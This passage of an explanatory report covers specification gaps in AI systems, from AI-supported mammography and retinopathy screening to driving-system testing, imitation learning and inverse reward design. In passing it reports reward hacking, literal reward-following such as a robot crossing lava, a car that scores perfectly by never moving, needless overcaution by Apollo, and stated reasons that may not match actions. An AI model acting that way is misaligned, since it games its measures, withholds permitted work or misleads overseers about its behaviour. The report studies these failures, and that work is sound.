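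The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. It succeeded, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* present the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

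Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338/420) and 73.8% in the control group (262/355), a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would probably have come to light later without AI, and others may be overdiagnosed, but both kinds raise the measured sensitivity.

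*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But many overdiagnosed cancers would also fit that description. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which is more reassuring. Later screening rounds should help to settle the matter, because the total number of cancers found in the double-reading group should catch up if the extra cancers were mostly found early.

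Better software alone may not explain why MASAI succeeded where American CAD had failed. The Swedish system showed marks on only about 30% of mammograms, whereas the older software put up to four marks on an average mammogram. MASAI also used the software's scores to decide which mammograms got a second reader. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, compared with more than 10% at the American facilities. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

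The study also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on diagnosis. It covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. A much larger British trial began recruiting in late 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether most mammograms need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

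### Google's eye screening in Thailand

When Google tested its detector of diabetic retinopathy in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer took up to 10 weeks. The software could produce a result in under 10 minutes, with over 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to see how the software worked in practice, and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

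The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures. Clinics also had to upload the images to a remote server, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in two hours.

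When the system worked, it helped a great deal. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

Rejecting poor images met the design specification, and with good reason, because a patient wrongly told they have no disease can lose their sight. But the clinics wanted more people to get a correct answer quickly, and a test that counts only the accepted images doesn't measure that. Suppose the software rejects 200 of 1,000 patients' images and reads the other 800 with 95% accuracy, giving 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones. With a looser quality threshold, it might reject 100 and read 900 with 94% accuracy, giving 846 right answers and 54 wrong ones. Then 86 more patients would get a correct answer the same day. Whether that is worth 14 more wrong answers depends on how many of those are missed cases of disease and how many rejected patients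 never reach the specialist.

The problem also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in a Philadelphia study, eye photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

After the fieldwork, Google's team began working with local staff on changes such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and the software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. An unreadable image was still a reason for referral, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% for a multisite Thai study. *Artificial Intelligence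 Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 commentary on the larger trial, lists open questions, including whether instant results make patients more likely to follow up a referral.

Google now puts more emphasis on training data that reflect the image quality clinics produce. In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, Google says the system has screened over 200,000 patients around the world. This figure shows that clinics can use the system, but it doesn't measure how many patients kept their sight because of it.

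### What a threshold does in each role

The same score can lead to very different care, depending on the job a clinic gives the software.

| Role | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | A mark appears on the image | The radiologist sees no mark |
| Triage | Two radiologists read the image | One radiologist reads it |
| Extra reader | A panel of radiologists discusses the case | The panel discusses it only if a radiologist asks |
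| Sole reader | The clinic refers the patient | Nobody else looks at the image |
| Choice of further test | The clinic offers another scan | The patient waits for the next screening |

A threshold that is safe when the software triages scans may be dangerous when it is the only reader, even though the software and its AUC are the same. MASAI's specification included several thresholds: a score of 8 for showing marks, 10 for a second reader, and 9.8 on a finer scale for the group that radiologists were told to recall.

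The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI as an independent reader. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, did about as well as two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that even when AI read alone, a high score sent a woman's mammogram to a consensus meeting, where radiologists discussed the case before anyone recalled her.

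Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose which women with a normal mammogram should have an MRI scan. The review co-authored by Milch had identified this gap, since a high risk score is of little use if nobody knows how to act on it. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women with high scores, MRI reduced failures of early detection more than fivefold, counting as failures interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and spread to the lymph nodes. According to UA.News' *Sweden*, the rate was 5 per 1,000 among women offered MRI and 26 per 1,000 among the others. The randomised part included 1,315 women, so if the groups were equal in size, that is only about 3 cases against 17, and the effect on deaths isn't yet known. But unlike an accuracy test, the trial tested the score together with the action that followed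 it.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Accurate software won't help patients if radiologists ignore it. Lehman and colleagues cite a large experiment in which marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) had no overall influence on how radiologists read mammograms. Ignoring the marks is understandable when nearly all of them are false alarms.

Radiologists can also trust software too much. In an experiment Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The danger is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers.

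Readers can also miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it. Ten readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result fits Lehman and colleagues' finding that radiologists who read with and without CAD caught fewer cancers with it.

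The same thing could have happened in MASAI, where radiologists could see a reassuringly low score while reading. But the trial tested clinicians and software together, which has the major advantage that its results already include any interval cancers missed for that reason.

Image-reading software may cause some harm that appears only when doctors work without it. In a randomised trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths during a colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. However, in a study of four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without such software found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill or vigilance. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so a different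 mix of patients could also explain the fall.

The law is also unclear about how much doctors should trust the software. Sánchez points out that doctors may be liable if they follow a wrong recommendation and misdiagnose a patient, or if they reject a correct one.

### Approval and monitoring

Google's system already had European clearance, which also covered Thailand, when the nurses began using it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that European and American rules focused mainly on accuracy and didn't explicitly require evidence of better outcomes for patients. An autonomous retinopathy detector, for example, met the FDA's targets in a 900-person trial, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Those requirements are sensible for a system that reads images on its own, but reading the image is only one of the steps in saving a patient's sight.

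Requiring proof of better outcomes before approval would be slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Software can change several times in that time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of a mammography system, the version number used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that installed the update and kept the rule "a score of 10 gets two readers" would therefore change which women got a second reader.

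Monitoring after approval can detect problems that the original tests missed, but individual doctors can't do it. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year sees about ten women with cancer. If CAD lowered her sensitivity from 87% to 85%, she would miss one more cancer every five years, and she would have no way to tell that the software was responsible. Lehman and colleagues could look for such a difference only because five regional registries had linked mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has called for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt AI. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun.

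## Which methods bring behaviour closer to what designers meant?

Engineers can search a specification for gaps before release. They can also replace some of its rules with examples of what people do or prefer, or correct the software after an incident.

### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm to prevent. Analysts list the hazards that could lead to it and draw a diagram of who or what controls the car. They then consider whether each command could be unsafe because it is missing, does harm when given, comes at the wrong time, or ends too soon. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might act that way, such as wrong information about the road. The method suits specification failures because a command can be unsafe even when every part works as designed.

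One hazard is a car moving while a pedestrian is beneath it, as happened in the Cruise crash. The relevant command is to hold the brakes after a collision. The entries below are invented, and a full analysis would have many more.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens | Possible cause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car pulls over with the pedestrian beneath it | The software drops people its sensors can no longer detect | Treat a person last detected beside the car as possibly beneath it |
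| Harmful when given | The car stays put when rescuers need it moved | Rescuers have no way to release the brakes | Give rescuers a manual release |
| Too late | The car rolls forward before it stops for good | The software classifies the collision first | Hold the brakes first, then classify |
| Ends too soon | The car drives off after a pause | A remote agent who can't see beneath the car clears it to go | Require evidence of where the person is |

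A car that strictly followed the first requirement would block the street, because people often walk close to a stopped car and disappear from its sensors, and the car would have to wait for each of them. Designers might therefore apply the rule only after the car has touched something or detected a collision nearby. STPA reveals this choice, but designers still have to make it. STPA also can't help with hazards that nobody lists.

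ISO 21448, the newer of the two car safety standards, makes this kind of search part of development. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an odd road layout, that turn a weakness in the design into unsafe behaviour. They change the design or its limits of use to handle known conditions, and test to find others. Then they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Some risk always remains. Graubohm and Maurer (2024) explain in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a German handbook chapter on designing automated vehicles, that even a tightly restricted setting can produce any number of different situations. Requirements can therefore be incomplete and introduce faults before anyone writes the car's software. Graubohm and Maurer want developers to disclose the remaining risks so that the public can debate how much is acceptable.

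### From conditions to required behaviour

A self-driving car's operational design domain specifies where and when it may drive, but not what it must do there. For example, limiting a car to city streets in daylight doesn't require it to stop for a school bus.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) addresses this gap with a list of 21 driving behaviours. The paper comes from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Eight of the behaviours are for highways, eight for cities, and five for hubs, the depots where vehicles queue and dock. Engineers can test a behaviour only after adding conditions and a pass mark. For example, they can test "change lanes" once it becomes "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap".

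Shinde and colleagues generate tests by combining each behaviour with six layers of conditions: the road's shape, its signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. In their worked example, a car must change lanes on a wet highway at night while another vehicle, 1.5 seconds from a collision, cuts into the lane it is moving into. To pass the test, the car must keep a minimum time gap, which they raise by an illustrative 20% for the weather. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle in the centre of the lane within three seconds.

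If each of the six layers had only five settings, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of conditions, and testing 21 behaviours under each would take 328,125 tests. Engineers have to select from these, and Shinde and colleagues know of no published measure of how well a selection represents the full set.

The list of behaviours also has gaps. It has no entry for what to do after a collision, so a team that treated it as complete could test all 21 behaviours thoroughly and never test the car with a dummy beneath it. It includes responding to emergency vehicles on highways but not in cities. Shinde and colleagues say that the list is only illustrative, and that existing tests rarely cover fallback behaviour such as coming to a safe stop. They also do not rank safety, legality, comfort and efficiency, so engineers would still need something like a rulebook to settle conflicts between them.

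### Hard tests and easy tests

Engineers can't run every test, so they often concentrate on the hardest ones and assume that a car that passes those will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption in simulation on eight openly available driving systems. Four have separate modules for tasks such as prediction and planning, and the other four are end-to-end AI systems, which learn to drive from sensor data.

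In each test the car had to merge, change lanes, or cross a junction with yield signs or traffic lights while another vehicle approached and a third was stopped further along the route. The car could go safely only if it reached the crossing point before the approaching vehicle and could still stop behind the stationary one. If the car needs three seconds to reach that point and the other vehicle is approaching at 15 m/s, that vehicle must be at least 45 metres away. A distance of 60 metres makes the test easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe at 45 metres is still safe.

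| Kind of failure | What the car did | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transition | Went when it should have waited, in a borderline case | All eight systems, in up to 71.5% of tests of one type |
| Irrational safety failure | Passed a harder test but failed an easier one | Five systems, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests where it occurred |
| Irrational overcaution | Waited when it could safely go, though it had gone in a harder test | One system, Apollo, in 12.7% of merges |
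| Overall failure | Failed from a given starting position wherever the other vehicles were | Six systems |

A learned driving system is not guaranteed to make a safer choice when it has more room, so a car can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. For example, the car might accelerate hard and get across when an approaching vehicle is 45 metres away, but accelerate gently and get hit when the vehicle is 60 metres away.

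Details that shouldn't matter can also change the result. LMDrive, a system built on a large language model, merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added another vehicle 10 metres behind that one, LMDrive waited for both to pass. In earlier work, the same team found that a system could pass a test and then fail it after they rotated the scene on the map.

A self-driving car that stops in time in one test may not do so in a test that starts later in the same manoeuvre, at a lower speed. A car that always brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. After 12 metres it has slowed to 27.5 m/s and needs another 63, the same distance as if it had started braking at 27.5 m/s. Seven of the eight systems lacked this consistency. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed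 to that speed from 30.

Test scores can mislead in other ways. Suppose two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only within 5 metres of the merge point. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, they will miss each other even if the car under test never reacts, so a pass would be luck. Failures can also be repetitive. Li and colleagues describe a program that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct. And if testers count only collisions, a car that never moves can get a perfect score. Scenario tests, like the stress tests for image models, reveal only the kinds of failure that testers chose to look for.

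Li and colleagues conclude that current methods can't give strong enough guarantees for driving systems, and that designers should build in consistency from the start. These conclusions are convincing for the eight systems they tested. Commercial robotaxis may be more consistent, but a company that relies on hard tests should have to show that its cars also pass the easier ones.

### Copying human drivers

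Designers can record people driving and train a network to copy them, which is known as imitation learning. This way, they don't have to write rules for driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. In its simplest form, imitation learning uses the usual −log p loss, with the driver's action as the labelled answer.

However, small errors can grow when a network learns by copying human drivers, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains. A mistake can take the car somewhere human drivers rarely went, where the network has little to copy and is more likely to go wrong again. If the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations human drivers get into, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, rather than Tε. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is 10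 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the network drive, has an expert say what to do in each situation it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and repeats the process. If the expert can recover quickly from the network's mistakes, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. They tested DAgger on video games. On a public road, it would mean letting a partly trained network drive into dangerous situations.

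Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network to imitate human driving, using 30 million examples from about 60 days of continuous driving. With imitation alone, the network sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it. The team therefore altered some recordings so that the car drifted up to half a metre off course and had to recover. They also added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road, and switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples.

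In 20 simulated tests with a parked car, the final version collided 10% of the time, compared with about half the time for earlier versions. It also recovered in all 20 tests where it started off course, while the pure imitator recovered in none. It then drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues said it couldn't yet fully match conventional planning software.

On 10,000 held-out recorded examples, the network trained only to imitate predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final version, although the final version drove far better. Choosing between them by this usual test would have meant choosing the worse driver. Prediction error is a poor proxy for driving because recorded examples don't test how the network handles the results of its own mistakes.

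Imitation can also teach a network the wrong reason for an action. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network that receives the car's recent motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because the human drivers in the recordings had always begun to slow. When such a network drives, no human starts the braking, so the car never stops. To prevent this, the team hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

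de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the same problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. This is a shortcut like those in medical images, but here the network's own actions make the shortcut fail.

De Haan and colleagues also report results from another team's driving experiment in a video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

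Their solution trains one network that can work with any subset of its inputs (10 inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets), then finds the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert. In tests, mostly in games and simple simulations, the method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. Researchers have studied the problem extensively since, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses the brake light as its classic example.

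Waymo researchers later combined imitation with trial and error in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022). They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and a simple reward that penalised the car only when it came within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. On the hardest scenarios, the combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

The imitation and reward parts of this objective each cover what the other omits. A car parked safely away from everything would get the highest possible reward, so the incentive to drive has to come from imitation. The collision part of the reward, as the paper defines it, measures distance only to other vehicles, so the network has to learn about pedestrians from human driving. The simulation replayed other road users exactly as recorded, so they couldn't react to the car, and the 38% may not hold on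 real streets.

### Learning from preferences and language

Designers can also ask people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of judgements, in which people watched two videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A common version of the method trains a model to give each option a score r, so that

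P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If path A scores 2 and path B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Further training then makes the driving network favour high-scoring paths. This method is useful for qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, such as passing a cyclist considerately. The 2026 survey of post-training for driving networks, discussed earlier, covers rewards learned from human feedback.

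Preferences are less useful for rare dangers. Suppose one way of passing the cyclist is quicker but leads to a collision once in 20,000 attempts. Someone who watched 1,000 recordings of it would have about a 5% chance of seeing a collision, and might well prefer the quicker path. Designers would still need an explicit safety rule, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or a large penalty for collisions.

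Designers can also express intent by giving instructions in words to driving systems built on language models. The text these models are trained on may also cover events missing from the driving data, such as a fire hose across the road. But a system that understands an instruction may still fail to follow it. In Li and colleagues' tests, LMDrive sometimes took a different route at junctions from the one it had been given. Newer systems may do better, and if a system writes out its reasons, engineers can check them. The written reasons may not be what determined the action, though, so engineers still have to test how the car drives.

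### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design aims to protect against things the designers never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it.

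The method considers many possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each feature of the terrain. Its probability is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, M̃ is the world she designed it for, and P(w) is the probability of w before anyone considers her reward. The robot works out how it would behave in M̃ under Alice's reward, and φ̃ counts the features it would meet there, such as squares of grass. The product w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. A higher β means assuming that Alice is better at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the rewards she could have written, so that w does not become more probable just by rating every kind of behaviour highly.

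Alice's world has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on w·φ̃ or Z(w), and her reward provides no evidence about it. A robot using this method is right to remain uncertain whether lava is good, bad or harmless, given the information it has.

The robot then has to plan under this uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the way through the lava takes 6 steps and the way round takes 10. Crossing the lava might also add 100 points, add nothing or cost 100, each with equal probability. On average the lava makes no difference, so crossing scores −6, going round scores −10, and a robot that uses the average crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the path with the best worst case:

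path = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

where ξ is a possible path and φ(ξ) counts its features. The worst case is −106 for crossing and −10 for going round, so the robot goes round.

In simulated grid worlds, a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. The method also helped when the robot received only raw sensor numbers and had no feature for lava. Both this robot and one that took the reward literally did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the familiar terrains. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design had to work from the classifier's output instead of the raw numbers, which made it harder to infer the true reward and the uncertainty about it.

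Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a baseline for comparing rewards, and one option they consider makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. That is safe in a grid world but could be dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway. Uncertainty about how bad it is to drag someone also wouldn't have helped much in a case like the Cruise crash, because the car had lost track of the pedestrian.

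Later work has kept the central idea but simplified it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds directly on the original method. *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (2024) uses a learned reward for city driving and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It estimates the uncertainty by running the reward network several times and measuring how much the outputs vary. With a penalty weight of 1, a path with an average reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6, while a path with an average reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 7.5 and is preferred. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that both models and people are uncertain about.

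These methods are easier to apply to neural networks, but they work only if the network's uncertainty estimate rises for unfamiliar inputs. A network can instead be confidently wrong about them. Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that neither human feedback nor inverse reward design could guarantee that a system's behaviour would match its designers' intentions, and no method in the later papers provides that guarantee.

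### Correction after release

Since no method finds every omission in advance, companies also have to learn from incidents, which they can do only if somebody notices them. A camera on a school bus can record a self-driving car that fails to stop, but a patient whose tumour goes undetected may never learn that software read her scan.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to trace a failed simulation to the responsible code. In one real fault, the driving software Apollo wouldn't overtake a nearly stationary vehicle. Its designers had intended a filter to remove predictions that nearby vehicles would change lanes, because these made the car too cautious. But the filter also removed correct predictions and left the software with a wrong one, in which the vehicle blocked the way. The repair restricted the filter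 to predicted lane changes.

The method compares the code with the intended behaviour described in the design documents. It ranked the faulty part of the code among its top five candidates for 77.8% of the real faults tested. Because it relies on those documents, it is much less likely to find a specification failure, in which the code matches the documents but the documents leave something out.

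While engineers work on a fix, a company can narrow the operational design domain, for example by keeping cars off the road when school buses are running. But it can't exclude the places where a pedestrian might end up beneath a car.

The company then has to show that the repair works. Replaying the incident with the new software is a good start, but it tests only one case, and Li and colleagues' results show that a small change in the scene can easily alter the outcome. Engineers should also vary the distances, speeds and directions, and add vehicles that shouldn't affect the outcome. They need to retest what worked before, too. One attempt to stop Whisper from inventing text in noise almost eliminated the problem but made the model useless for transcribing speech.

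Results from the road are stronger evidence if the company counts how often its cars encounter the situation. Suppose they used to pass a stopped school bus illegally once in 1,000 encounters. If a software update changed nothing, there would be a 37% chance of no violations in the next 1,000 encounters (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 5% chance of none in the next 3,000. A fleet that meets thousands of buses a week could collect this evidence quickly. Completing a recall isn't enough, since NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school-bus incidents it identified came after the software update.

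Repairs to very rare faults are harder to verify with road data. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same calculation, engineers would need 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to verify a repair, so they have to rely mainly on simulation and closed-course tests.

How many similar cases a repair covers depends on what the engineers change. Tesla removed rolling stops by disabling the feature that allowed them. After the Tempe crash, Uber made its software keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, which should help with anything that crosses the road. Cruise's recall improved how its cars detected collisions, but the cars could still lose track of a person beneath them in other ways.

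Separate testers can check whether a repair covers a hazard by preparing cases that the engineers writing the repair don't see. If the repair is meant to stop a car from driving off with a pedestrian beneath it, the testers could use a cyclist dummy instead, have the dummy fall from the other side, or put the car on a slope. If the car drives off in any of these tests, the repair doesn't yet cover the hazard.
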